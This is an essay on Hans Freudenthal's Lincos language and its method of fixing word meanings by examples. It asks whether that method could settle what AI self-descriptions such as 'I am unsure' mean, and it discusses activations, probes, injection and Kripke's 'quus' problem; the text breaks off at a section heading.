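# Lincos, Freudenthal's language built up from mathematics, as a way to fix what AI systems mean when they describe themselves

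## What Lincos is and the question about AI self-descriptions

Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*, Latin for "cosmic language") is an artificial language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960. He designed it for radio transmission to intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who would know no human language and would have to learn Lincos from the broadcast alone. The lessons begin with numbers, which a series of pulses can show directly, and work up to words such as "know", "perceive" and "good".

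A related difficulty arises when an AI system describes itself, as when a chatbot answers a question with "I am unsure" or interrupts a task with "I noticed something odd". Readers automatically give these words their ordinary meaning. Between people this is usually safe, because speaker and listener have similar minds and learned the words in similar ways. Nobody knows how far either condition holds for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its chatbot Claude should think and behave, explains the choice of "it" for Claude by calling Claude an entity "to which existing terms often don't neatly apply". The company adds that Claude may be less sure than a human whether its introspective reports match what happens inside it.

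*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) argues that a model able to examine its own states would give people a powerful tool for judging its safety, while people would have little reason to trust what a model without that ability said about itself. In either case, people need to know what the words in such reports mean. Freudenthal had a method for giving words a meaning from scratch. The question is whether the same steps could fix what "unsure" means when a machine applies it to itself.

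### Freudenthal's project

Freudenthal (1905–1990) was born in Germany and spent his career in the Netherlands, from 1946 as a professor at Utrecht. According to Freethink's *How to talk to aliens*, he escaped from a Nazi work camp, won a literary prize while in hiding in Amsterdam, and helped to reform mathematics teaching in Dutch schools after the war. His work on teaching has more to do with Lincos than his research in topology does, since the book is as much a syllabus as a language. Freudenthal assumed that his pupils already knew the mathematics but not the language. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) explains that a teacher of children can assume the reverse.

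Lorenzo De Piccoli, in Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I*, quotes Freudenthal's hope that the messages in his book, *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse, Part I*, would carry mathematics and "in principle the whole bulk of our knowledge". Writing for extraterrestrials was partly a way to get started. Freudenthal had tried several times to build a general language with the tools of modern logic, had failed, and decided that he needed a "concrete, sharply-defined and rather narrow problem" to begin from. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) wrote to him that he was well aware Lincos "is really not at all about interstellar communication". Lentink (2025), in *The Cosmic Language*, argues that Freudenthal had goals in mathematics education and formal linguistics as well as contact with other worlds. Applying his method to AI systems is therefore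 less of a departure from his aims than it first seems.

The book has four chapters:

- "Mathematics" goes from counting through algebra to sets and elementary logic.
- "Time" introduces durations, a ticking clock, and words for "before", "after" and "happen".
- "Behaviour" stages conversations among invented characters, who question and correct one another, make promises and play games.
- "Space, Motion, Mass" ends with relativity, after directions for finding the Solar System.

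Freudenthal planned a second volume on matter, the Earth, life and, again, behaviour. It never appeared, and De Piccoli believes that he never wrote it. The third chapter of the first volume is therefore the only source of Lincos words for states of mind. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, a magazine article written in 1958, Freudenthal (1980) estimated that the first volume's vocabulary of some two hundred words, not counting the purely mathematical and logical ones, took several hundred pages to explain, and he called even that vocabulary tentative.

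### A lesson with no replies

Freudenthal designed Lincos for receivers who know no earthly language and cannot be shown anything. Bruno Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), compares this with the ways people normally learn to speak. Adults learn a foreign language through one they already know, while children learn among people who point, smile, frown and correct mistakes. Lincos can use neither method, and because its messages travel in only one direction, the sender never finds out if a lesson has failed. Joseph Blum, in a *Book Review* for the US National Security Agency, concludes that the first few lessons are crucial, because a receiver who misses them will understand nothing that follows.

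Lincos has a broadcast version and a written version. The broadcast version consists of radio signals of various lengths and wavelengths. The signals make up words, the words make up sentences, and the sentences make up what Freudenthal called program texts, each of which introduces a word or a rule by example. The written version is a code for human readers, with mathematical symbols and clipped Latin words such as *Num* for "natural number". Freudenthal compared these code-words to the sign "$", which stands for "dollar" without resembling it. He put off choosing most of the signals, since one arbitrary signal would do as well as another. The exceptions were what he called ideophonetic words, signals that show what they mean, such as four pulses for the number four.

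It is easy to forget the difference between the printed and broadcast versions of Lincos, and doing so makes the method look better than it is. A human who sees *Sci* in the book thinks of the Latin *scire*, "to know", and feels that the lesson has succeeded, but the receiver gets an arbitrary radio signal and has only the examples to learn from. An AI system's "I am unsure" raises much the same problem, because readers have a lifetime of human associations with the English word and credit the machine with all of them. A fair test would have to determine what the examples alone establish.

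### What the receiver must bring

Freudenthal assumed that the receiver of Lincos would be, in a
 phrase Blum quotes, "human or at least humanlike as to his mental state", whatever its anatomy. According to Bassi, this means that the receivers must have radio equipment that measures duration and frequency, and an intuitive grasp of arithmetic close to ours. They must hear a pause as a separation and a longer pause as a stronger one. They also need a language of their own which, however different from ours, treats context, presupposition and implication in essentially the same way.

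That last requirement is demanding, and Latronico (2008) adds to it in *Communication Against Logical Form*. A finite list of examples never strictly determines how to continue, so the receiver has to assume that a speaker meant something by the message and work out what it was. Latronico concludes that many of the later lessons illustrate concepts the receiver already has and do not teach them to a receiver who lacks them.

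Freudenthal could assume that extraterrestrials had humanlike minds, since without that assumption there would have been no project. Whether an AI system has such a mind is a factual question, and it matters most for psychological words such as "doubt", because a system can do arithmetic without having anything that deserves the name.

### Older attempts at a universal language

People wanted a language that carries its own explanation long before radio. De Piccoli begins with the English scholars who tried to build "philosophical languages" in the seventeenth century. In the scheme that John Wilkins published in 1668, *Zi* meant a beast, *Zip* a beast of the cat kind and *Zipi* a cat. The spelling of a word gave its definition, but only if one accepted Wilkins's catalogue of the universe, which put bears among the cats. Leibniz dropped the catalogue and imagined a *characteristica universalis*,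 a set of rules for operating on symbols that would let two disputing philosophers calculate who was right. Giuseppe Peano devised a working notation for arithmetic in 1889 and hoped that every science would add its own symbols. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead developed the logical side further, and Lincos takes its written punctuation from their system of dots. Freudenthal complained that logicians studied these notations but still used ordinary language to communicate with each other, and he wanted a notation that people could talk in. Bassi observes that he therefore let back in much of the irregularity and dependence on context that Leibniz had hoped to abolish, because people need them in order to communicate.

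### Language models and their internal states

Chatbots run on language models. A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. It produces statements about itself the same way it produces recipes and computer code, by predicting text.

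As the network processes a text, each layer in turn computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called **activations**. These change with every input, unlike the network's adjustable numbers, which stay fixed after training. The activations at a given layer can be pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that moving along a particular line in this space often corresponds to more or less of some concept, and they call such a line a **direction**. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists refusal, sentiment, truth and political belief among its examples.

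A researcher typically finds a direction by running two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other. In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) obtained a direction for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. The researcher chooses the label based on which prompts were used. When Lindsey added this direction to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported something to do with loudness or shouting. Capitals often signify shouting, so neither description is plainly wrong, and the numbers in the direction alone do not show which is better.

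**Injection** means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. It replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and the number *α* sets the strength, and the computation continues from there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use injection to change behaviour, for instance to make a model more honest or more sycophantic.

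A **probe** is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, whereas injection changes it. The researcher collects activations *h* from a layer, labels each by whether the concept is present, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats the score on new inputs as a measure of how strongly that layer represents the concept. A good score shows that an outsider can read the information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

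### Three questions about a self-description

When a model produces "I am unsure", at least three things can go wrong, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Freudenthal's problem was how to tell whether a listener attaches the intended meaning to a word. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, call the failure the "kangaroo effect", after the apocryphal story that Captain Cook's expedition asked for the name of the animal and wrote down the answer without being able to check how the informant had understood the question. Two readings of a word can agree on every case presented so far and differ only on one that nobody has presented. Lederberg raised the same worry in his letter to Freudenthal. He asked what could ever prove an interpretation of a lost language such as Etruscan correct, and could suggest little beyond looking for internal inconsistency.

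Even when a word's meaning has been fixed, a speaker may not use it with that meaning. In Lincos the speaker is Freudenthal, who knows what he means by "know", but a language model learned its words from other people's sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount models' reports of an inner life. The training text is full of such reports, and a model can play a character that claims to be conscious just as well as one that denies it. So a model might produce "unsure" wherever a polite human writer would have hedged, whether or not its answer was likely to be wrong. Finding out whether it does this requires looking at how it uses the word over many cases.

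Lindsey calls a self-description grounded if the internal state it describes causes it, so that a different state would have changed the description accordingly. A true description can be ungrounded. For example, a model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the usual design of such networks) because its developers trained it to give that answer, without drawing on anything about its own construction. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise require an introspective report to rest on the model's internal activity at the time. A state can also be present and go unreported. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected what he labels a pain state into language models. The state could change a model's behaviour, and a probe could still find it at the point where the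 answer took shape. Yet when he simply asked, the models reported it hardly more often than in matched control runs, even though training could teach them to name it without error.

A report can also be grounded and still be misunderstood. Suppose a model has an internal state that responds to rare spellings and reliably causes it to output the words "something odd". The report is grounded, and the model uses the phrase consistently, but an engineer who takes it as a warning of sabotage has misunderstood it.

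Lincos directly addresses only the listener's side of this problem. Freudenthal knew what he meant, and since his sentences were about arithmetic, physics and invented characters, nobody had to ask whether some state inside him had caused them. For AI systems, the method would have to work in both directions. A person would teach the model a word by examples, then become the listener when the model applied the word to itself. This is more work, but it has two advantages that Freudenthal lacked. The teacher can give the model new cases and see how it responds, and researchers can inspect or alter its activations while it does so.

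As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of Lincos on AI self-descriptions, and there are hardly any trials on learners of any kind. In his review, Blum suggested experiments with people and hoped that "some generous foundation" would pay for them. Two Canadian astrophysicists, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, beamed messages in the tradition of Lincos at nearby stars in 1999 and 2003, but a broadcast without a reply cannot test whether anyone learns from it. Cordella and Cappelli write that nobody had tested any protocol of this sort before they did, and their experiment comes closest to testing Lincos on AI self-descriptions. They gave two language models made-up vocabularies that divide 32 simple scenes in incompatible ways, and had a scripted learner work out one vocabulary from how its speaker used it. The words stood for such things as "red and fast" or "an even number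 of objects", so the experimenters could look up the right answer for each one, but there is no such answer key for "unsure" when a model uses it to describe itself.

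## Starting with numbers and durations, then building by examples

Freudenthal began Lincos with arithmetic partly because a receiver who can count can check every sentence in the opening lessons. He also had very little choice. Unlike a teacher in a room, who can hold up a stone and name it, a radio transmitter can present only its own signal.

### What a radio signal can show

A signal can show only the properties it has, and few of these are useful. Four pulses are an example of the number four, and a three-second signal is an example of that duration. Latronico therefore counts numbers and time as the only two kinds of concept Freudenthal can introduce by ostension, that is, by presenting the thing itself. A radio wave also has a frequency, but that is just the number of oscillations in a given time.

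Ideophonetic words, in Freudenthal's phrase, "both signify and represent their significance". Five pulses, for example, can show the number five but not four. The sender could swap the signals for "plus" and "minus" before the broadcast began without losing anything, but Shells and Pebbles points out that Freudenthal insisted on keeping the essential features of an ideophonetic word unchanged.

Lincos punctuation works similarly, with pauses in place of brackets. To send 2 × (3 + 4), the transmitter pauses longer after the multiplication sign than on either side of the plus sign, which groups 3 + 4 together. Freudenthal thought a listener would need no explanation of this, "if he understands anything at all". The listener can also check the grouping by arithmetic, since 2 × (3 + 4) is 14 and (2 × 3) + 4 is 10, so only one grouping can make the equation true.

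In *extraterrestrial*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Itkonen (2000) wonders whether Freudenthal's starting assumption that nobody can send pictures through space is out of date. In a sense it is. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope transmitted a picture as 1,679 binary digits, in the hope that a receiver would arrange them in a 23-by-73 rectangle, since 23 and 73 are the number's only prime factors. But pictures also rely on conventions. The receiver must do some arithmetic to assemble the picture, then guess that a cluster of marks is the outline of a body.

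### From pulses to algebra

According to Bassi, the broadcast opens with some vocabulary out of context, then moves on to simple comparisons and sums. Each line below begins a long run of similar sentences.

| Program text | New word |
|---|---|
| • • • • •  >  • • • | greater than |
| • • •  <  • • • • • | less than |
| • • • •  =  • • • • | equals |
| • • • •  +  • •  =  • • • • • • | plus |
| • • • • • •  −  • •  =  • • • • | minus |

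For the receiver, each printed sign is an unfamiliar signal between groups of pulses.

The order of the lines matters, and in his magazine article Freudenthal showed why by starting badly on purpose. Suppose that the first message consists of four pulses, an unknown signal POF, two pulses, an unknown signal RIK, and six pulses:

```
4 POF 2 RIK 6
```

In 4 POF 2 RIK 6, Freudenthal wants the receiver to take POF as "plus" and RIK as "equals", which gives 4 + 2 = 6. But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6" and is just as true. His other example, 2 POF 1 RIK 3, also fits both readings. More examples like these would not help, because any numbers that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c* also satisfy *a* = *c* − *b*.

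To limit ambiguity, Freudenthal allows only one unknown word in each sentence. He begins with sentences that have the same number on both sides, such as 4 RIK 4. If RIK meant "subtracted from", this would read "4 subtracted from 4", which is a number rather than a statement, so a receiver who expects statements will reject that reading. Once the receiver knows that RIK means "equals", POF is the only unknown word in 4 POF 2 RIK 6, and "plus" fits.

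A single example doesn't settle what its symbols mean, though it is easy to think it does. Itkonen, summarizing Lincos forty years later, gives 1 § 1 * 11 as a first lesson, with 11 standing for two beeps, and says that "of course" it means 1 + 1 = 2. It could equally mean that 1 equals 1 subtracted from 2, with § as "equals" and * as "subtracted from".

Even the improved version is ambiguous. The sentence 4 RIK 4 is true whether RIK means "equals" or "is at most". A receiver who chose "is at most" could then read POF as "minus", so that 4 POF 2 RIK 6 would mean "4 minus 2 is at most 6". That is true, as is every other sentence of this pattern, because subtracting a number never gives more than adding it. The evidence against this reading is the absence of sentences like 3 RIK 5, which a sender who meant "at most" would surely have included. The book makes the omission easier to notice by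 teaching "greater than" and "less than" first, so that "equals" appears exactly where neither fits, but the receiver still has to draw a conclusion from what the sender left out.

AI systems usually use more than one word whose meaning is uncertain when they describe themselves. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it calls itself "fairly confident". "Confident" might mean 90 per cent, with "fairly" lowering that a good deal, or 75 per cent, with "fairly" lowering it very little. The model's record fits both interpretations, and a person who chooses the wrong one will misjudge the model when it calls itself simply "confident".

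Pulses become unwieldy for large numbers, so Freudenthal next equates them with binary numerals:

```
•          =  1
• •        =  10
• • •      =  11
• • • •    =  100
• • • • •  =  101
```

Freudenthal preferred binary because he saw no reason to assume that rational beings elsewhere have ten fingers. After this lesson the numerals are arbitrary signals connected to quantities only by the list, and the receiver has to work out the place-value rule by noticing that the numerals gain a digit at two, four and eight. Freudenthal's article and Bassi's survey both use decimal numerals for the sake of human readers.

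Freudenthal introduces variables by sending sentences that differ in only one number, then replacing that number with a new signal. He starts with 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, repeats the inequality with 13 and then 1 in place of 3, and ends with 4 + *a* > 2 + *a*.

The receiver is supposed to conclude that *a* stands for any number. It might instead take *a* as a name for one number, say 17, and the text would not contradict it, since whatever holds for every number holds for 17. The receiver can't rule out that reading until the same letter turns out to be 5 in one problem and 11 in another.

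Freudenthal introduces the word for "implies" by placing it between two formulas, the second of which always follows from the first, as in *x* + 2 = 7 → *x* = 5. This example would also fit "if and only if", because the inference works in both directions. An example such as *a* > 5 → *a* > 3 rules out that reading. He introduces "and" and "or" the same way, and then zero, negative numbers and fractions in settings familiar from school algebra.

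Fractions introduce "and so on", which Freudenthal called the key to all mathematics. In binary, one third is 0.010101..., so the sender has to stop after some of the digits and add the new term. The receiver is less likely to misread this lesson than most, because it can do the division itself. The same remainder keeps coming back, which proves that the digits repeat forever, so the receiver knows what the sender left out.

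By the end of the chapter the receiver has met the real and complex numbers, the axioms of modern algebra, and words for "true", "false" and "proposition". Blum thought it highly plausible that a humanlike person who knew our kind of mathematics could learn all of this.

### How far examples reach

These lessons use what Freudenthal called quasi-general definition, in which he presents a number of cases and expects the receiver to generalize. A general definition covers every case at once, as Peano's postulates do for the natural numbers. But stating the postulates takes logical vocabulary that the receiver does not yet have, and Bassi notes that Freudenthal left them out deliberately.

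Latronico describes a full quasi-general definition as containing some instances of the concept, some rules that hold for everything under it, and at least one thing that does not fall under it. For "prime number", the instances might be 3, 5 and 7, and the rule might be that a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself. The non-instance matters because a receiver who has seen only 3, 5 and 7 might think the word means "odd", and learning that 9 is not prime corrects this.

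Latronico's objection that examples never dictate the next case applies even to "=". If a receiver has seen "=" used only with the numbers from 1 to 5, no rule covers a sentence that begins "6 =", and in a strictly formal system that sentence would be meaningless or wrong. Teaching by examples resembles mathematical induction, which proves a claim for 1 and then proves that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. But a finite set of examples cannot supply the second proof, and the receiver does not yet have a language in which to state it.

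In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke made this kind of problem famous in a book about Wittgenstein. Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and invents an operation called "quus":

```
x quus y = x + y    if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5        otherwise
```

Someone's past sums can all fit "quus" as well as "plus", because the two rules differ only in cases that person has not yet tried. Given 68 and 57, for example, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. A Lincos receiver has the same problem with the signal Freudenthal intends as "plus". An example with larger numbers would not rule out every alternative, since a rule that departs from addition only at a million and above would still fit the whole broadcast.

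Kripke's sceptic raises a deeper problem than a learner's ignorance by asking what makes it true that the speakers themselves meant "plus" all along. Their past answers cannot settle this, because those answers also fit "quus". They might reply that they were following a rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, but the sceptic then asks how they know that "count" does not have an equally odd meaning. It is also not enough that they would have answered 125 if asked. People are disposed to make mistakes, so what they would say is not always what they should say given what they mean.

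Kripke takes Wittgenstein to concede that there is no such fact and to look to the community instead. We count people as meaning "plus" if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they go wrong. Few commentators accept that this was Wittgenstein's view. Either way, it doesn't help Lincos much, because nobody is there to correct the receiver.

Freudenthal relies instead on the receiver to work out what the sender meant. Someone who wanted to teach "quus" would have shown a case above 57, because nobody could learn it otherwise. The same reasoning rules out reading RIK as "at most".

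This answer is sensible, but it works only between minds that find the same continuation natural. A creature that found "quus" natural would expect a sender who meant "plus" to give some warning. The risk is small in arithmetic, because anyone who has built a radio receiver has had to add large numbers correctly and would have noticed if they were using "quus". It is much harder to think of a practical task that would force a stranger, or an AI system, to group cases of doubt the way people do.

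### A true answer that is no answer, and a set of all sets

A question in Lincos is a request for an unknown. For example, ?*x* *x* + 2 = 7 means "which *x* satisfies *x* + 2 = 7?", and ?*x* binds its variable much as "for every *x*" does in logic. Answers can also be general. If *a* is less than *b*, the answer to ?*x* *x* + *a* = *b* is *x* = *b* − *a*. Freudenthal introduced questions this early because he wanted to present mathematics as an "art of discovering" and not merely as a store of truths.

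The right answer to a question such as ?*x* *x* = 10 + 1 is *x* = 11. The reply *x* = 10 + 1 is equally true but would not seem to answer the question, and the receiver has no way of knowing this. Freudenthal used "=" to replace pulses with numerals, so the receiver has good reason to think that equal expressions are interchangeable everywhere. He cannot explain that 11 and 10 + 1 are different, because the obvious way to say so in Lincos is a false statement. He also cannot yet show someone rejecting an answer, because the staged conversations don't begin until the third chapter. He can only send acceptable answers and hope the receiver notices that the sum has always been worked out.

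Latronico concludes that the two expressions differ in how people use them. Someone who asks for a sum does not yet have the result, and the answer 10 + 1 leaves it still to be worked out. To see this, the receiver must think of the question as coming from someone who wants to find something out, and there is no such person in the mathematics of the first chapter.

Freudenthal introduces sets by naming particular ones, with sentences such as 7 ∈ *Pri*, "7 belongs to the set of primes". From these sentences alone, the receiver could treat "∈ *Pri*" as a single word meaning "is prime" and never suspect that sets are involved. So Freudenthal introduces *Agg*, from the Latin *aggregatum*, as the set to which every set belongs. He gives examples of sets and some axioms, and then needs an example of something that is not a set.

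A number would be the natural choice, but Freudenthal follows the tradition in the foundations of mathematics that defines numbers as sets of sets. That leaves him without an ordinary object to use. He turns to a connective, the word for "and", and sends

```
¬ (∧ ∈ Agg)
```

which means "'and' is not a set". By the rules the receiver has learned so far, this is not even a sentence, since "and" joins two statements and cannot be the subject of one. The receiver must resist the temptation to discard it as noise and work out what a sender could have meant by it. Latronico thinks that only a receiver who already has a theory of sets comparable to Freudenthal's could do so. A receiver without one might reasonably decide that *Agg* means "noun".

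Latronico does not think this is a very large assumption about beings who have advanced mathematics, but it means the lesson only labels an idea the receiver already had. Latronico also notes that the treatment of sets leads to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Freudenthal states the paradox in Lincos and rejects it as bad, though not as false.

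### Seconds, clocks and metres

The second chapter returns to something the signal can show. Freudenthal sends an unknown word, a long dash, the word for "equals", another unknown word and a number:

```
Dur ————————— = Sec 3
```

He repeats the sentence with dashes of other lengths, each with its own number. The receiver measures the dashes, finds that the numbers are proportional to the lengths, and concludes that *Dur* means "duration" and *Sec* is the unit. Since the dash with the number three lasts three seconds, the receiver can convert a second into its own units.

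A wave with frequency *f* that lasts for a time *t* goes through *f* × *t* oscillations. If every dash had the same frequency, the number of oscillations would be proportional to the duration, and *Dur* could refer to either. Freudenthal therefore repeats the text on different wavelengths. When the frequency doubles, a three-second dash contains twice as many oscillations, but the number in the sentence is still 3, so the receiver can rule out oscillations. A careful sender might vary the power too, because at constant power a dash's energy is also proportional to its duration, and *Dur* could refer to energy.

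The lesson breaks the rule about doubtful words, because *Dur* and *Sec* are both new. If *Dur* meant "twice the duration of" and *Sec* meant a unit of two seconds, every sentence in the series would still be true. A sentence that used *Sec* without *Dur* would reveal the mistake. Until one arrives, the receiver has to assume that the sender wouldn't double both sides for no reason.

Freudenthal teaches "before" and "after" with pairs of dashes on different wavelengths and a statement of which came first. Then he installs a clock, which ticks on a wavelength of its own for the rest of the broadcast, along with instructions for reading it. The clock allows him to mention things that have already happened. The transmitter produces a noise between two clock readings, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and afterwards sends

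```
t₁ Usq t₂ Fit [noise]
```

where *Usq* means "until", *Fit* means "happens" and the bracket stands for a replica of the noise. The whole sentence amounts to "from *t*₁ until *t*₂ there happened this". It is an ingenious arrangement, since the broadcast supplies both the event and the report of it, and a receiver who has kept a recording can compare the two. Blum still expected the words for events to be harder to learn than what came before, and supposed that Freudenthal was counting on later chapters to help.

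Freudenthal doesn't introduce a unit of length until the fourth chapter. His data on the average size of adult humans allow a rough estimate of it. Blum reports that Freudenthal considered several better methods and settled on an indirect one, stating the speed of light as a number. Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second, so if the receiver finds that light covers *L* of its own units in the same time, a metre must be *L* divided by 299,792,458 of those units.

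This makes the metre only as accurate as the receiver's idea of a second, which comes from measuring dashes. If the two planets are moving apart, each dash arrives slightly stretched. At 30 kilometres per second the error is about one part in ten thousand. Latronico mentions this objection only to set it aside, since it does not touch the question of how one teaches a language. Freudenthal's next step happens to deal with it anyway. He sends the formula for the wavelengths *λ* of the light that hydrogen emits,

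1/*λ* = *R* (1/*m*² − 1/*n*²),

where *m* and *n* are whole numbers, *n* is the larger, and *R* is the Rydberg constant, roughly 10,970,000 per metre. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, the formula gives a red line at about 656 nanometres. Hydrogen is the same everywhere, so the receiver can measure that line in its own laboratory, compare the result with Freudenthal's figure and obtain the metre without relying on the dashes at all. It can then use the speed of light in reverse to correct its value for the second.

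The blog The Universe of Discourse describes a later interstellar message that defines its units from hydrogen alone. The message gives a wavelength and a frequency for each spectral line, such as 656.2852 nanometres and 456.8021 terahertz for the red line. The product of each pair is very nearly 299,792,458 metres per second, the speed of light, so a receiver who misunderstands one of the numbers will find that the products disagree.

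Blum notes that Freudenthal gives the receiver many such ways to confirm a correct guess, including the gravitational constant, the mass of a hydrogen atom and the distances between astronomical bodies. The receiver can therefore be surer of the physical units than of *Agg*, the word for "set", even though the units come three chapters into the course. It can work out the metre in two ways and check whether the lengths match, but for *Agg* it has only Freudenthal's examples and its own sense of what he meant.

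### Brouwer's influence

Freudenthal gave a practical reason for beginning with numbers: "We cannot introduce things visually, hence our start cannot be concrete." Daniele Sansoni, writing in Shells and Pebbles, believes there was also a philosophical reason. Freudenthal's mentor was L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, the view that mathematics is a construction of the mind and does not depend on language. Brouwer derived the natural numbers from the experience of time. When one sensation gives way to another, the mind remembers the first and so has two things. Repeating this step gives three, four and the rest.

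Sansoni finds the same pattern in the opening of the broadcast. Pulse and pause alternate as sensation and stillness do in Brouwer's account, and the receiver has to group similar sequences together. The only ideophonetic words in Lincos stand for numbers and durations, which are the basic materials of intuitionism. Sansoni doubts that this is a coincidence or just a result of using radio.

Some biographical evidence supports this. Freudenthal edited a volume of Brouwer's collected works, and in 1972 he acknowledged that Brouwer's view of mathematics had influenced his ideas about teaching it. Brouwer was also an editor of the series in which *Lincos* appeared. But the two men had fallen out in the 1940s, and the book never mentions Brouwer, although it discusses Russell and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Brouwer also thought that a speaker could at best prompt a listener to form a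 mental construction similar to his own, with no guarantee that the two would match.

The limits of a radio signal seem enough to explain why Freudenthal began with numbers and durations. The signal offers hardly anything else to point to, so a designer who had never heard of intuitionism would have begun there too. Brouwer would have disliked much of what Freudenthal builds from this start, since intuitionists do not accept a completed totality such as the set of all sets.

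## Introducing words for saying, knowing, perceiving and approving

The third chapter of Lincos is about human behaviour. A transmitter cannot present behaviour as directly as it presents the number four, but it can broadcast a conversation. Freudenthal therefore used "a sort of radio-play", from which the receiver learns words such as "say", "know" and "perceive" by following what the characters do. He compared this with showing numbers by dots and durations by dashes. The comparison overstates the similarity, because four pulses are an actual example of four, while the characters are fictional. Bassi notes that the receiver has to follow the play as a theatre spectator would, as if the events were really happening.

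### Characters who can only talk

The characters are called Ha, Hb and Hc, and a few opening sentences establish that they are not numbers. Lincos has no words yet for space or movement, so the characters have no bodies and can only speak. Freudenthal counts communication by any means as speaking. The characters talk about mathematics because the receiver knows no other subject.

| Lincos | Meaning |
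|---|---|
| Ha Inq Hb. ?*x* 2*x* = 5 | Ha asks Hb which number, doubled, gives 5 |
| Hb Inq Ha. 5/2 | Hb answers correctly |
| Ha Inq Hb. Ben | Ha approves |

*Inq* comes from the Latin *inquit*, "says". The receiver already knows how Lincos expresses questions, so it can see that the second line answers the first, which suggests two parties taking turns. Clock readings before and after a remark let the characters refer back to it. In one text, Hb asks Hc who put a certain question to him between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and Hc replies "Ha".

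Bassi reports that Freudenthal adds many more examples, some to show that "Ha Inq Hb" has parts and others to show that the first name belongs to the speaker. The second point is hard to get across, because the conversation in the table makes equally good sense if the receiver takes *Inq* to mean "hears from": Hb asks the question, Ha answers it and Hb approves. The exchange with Hc also still makes sense, with Hc asking Hb whom he had questioned and Hb replying "Ha". A message from one character to several others would help, since the wrong reading would have several people saying the same thing at once, which people seldom do, but the receiver would have to know that about people.

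### True but bad

Freudenthal thought a play about behaviour could not show only good actions, so he gives his characters a word of approval, *Ben*, and one of disapproval, *Mal*. If right answers always got *Ben* and wrong ones *Mal*, the receiver could take the words as synonyms of "true" and "false", which it has already learned. The next text distinguishes the two pairs of words.

| Lincos | Meaning |
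|---|---|
| Ha Inq Hb. ?*x* 4*x* = 10 | Ha asks which number, multiplied by 4, gives 10 |
| Hb Inq Ha. 10/4 | Hb gives a true answer |
| Ha Inq Hb. Mal | Ha disapproves |
| Hb Inq Ha. 1/2 | Hb gives a false answer |
| Ha Inq Hb. Mal | Ha disapproves |
| Hb Inq Ha. 5/2 | Hb gives a true answer in lowest terms |
| Ha Inq Hb. Ben | Ha approves |

The false answer is 1/2 in Blum's version and 1/4 in Bassi's, but the lesson depends on the answer 10/4. It is correct, and Ha rejects it only because Hb has not reduced the fraction. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, retells the lesson without the 10/4 line and translates the two words as "correct" and "incorrect". A receiver who got the same shortened lesson would have no reason to translate the two words differently.

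Freudenthal can now explain, as he could not in the first chapter, why 10 + 1 is a poor answer to someone who wants a sum. In a dialogue that Latronico reproduces, Ha asks how much 100 + 1 is and Hb replies "100 + 1". Ha tells him that his sentence is true but that his saying it is bad. The word for "bad", *Mal*, applies here to the event of uttering the sentence.

Blum describes a text in which Ha asks Hb for a number whose square is 25. Hb answers with the equation 5 × 5 = 25, and when Ha disapproves, Hb points out that the equation is true. Ha replies "true but bad", because *x*² = 25 does not imply *x* = 5, and accepts "5 or −5". In another text, Ha asks Hb a question and Hc interrupts with the right answer. Ha disapproves, then approves when Hb gives the same answer.

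Umberto Eco, in *Space Languages*, compares the receivers to circus animals whose trainer rewards the right response. The animals get food, but the receivers get only a signal they are supposed to interpret as "OK". The receivers are worse off than the animals because they never answer a question and can only watch one character, Ha, reward another, Hb. They might also conclude that *Ben* means "finished" and *Mal* "not finished", because in these texts the characters keep trying after *Mal* and stop after *Ben*. To rule that out, Freudenthal would need a case in which someone condemns an act that ended the matter, such as a successful lie.

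Latronico objects that the receiver cannot tell what all the bad acts have in common. They include answers that are false, uninformative or obscure, and answers from someone nobody asked. The only common feature he finds is that each breaks a norm of conversation. Years after Lincos appeared, the philosopher Paul Grice described such norms as maxims, by which people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, clear, brief and relevant. Freudenthal has no vocabulary for stating the maxims and can only illustrate them. Latronico gives the example of the people in Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* who communicate by holding up objects, and who would see a list of unrelated faults.

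Bassi is more hopeful and thinks a receiver who shares the fundamentals could learn many rules of behaviour from Lincos itself. That seems right for particular rules. Reducing fractions is a custom of human classrooms, and a receiver that had never heard of it could learn it from the contrast between 10/4 and 5/2. It is much harder to learn from examples why an unreduced fraction and an interruption are both called *Mal*. A receiver could memorize the examples, apply *Mal* correctly to all of them, and still not know whether it also applies to a broken promise.

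### Knowing as having been told

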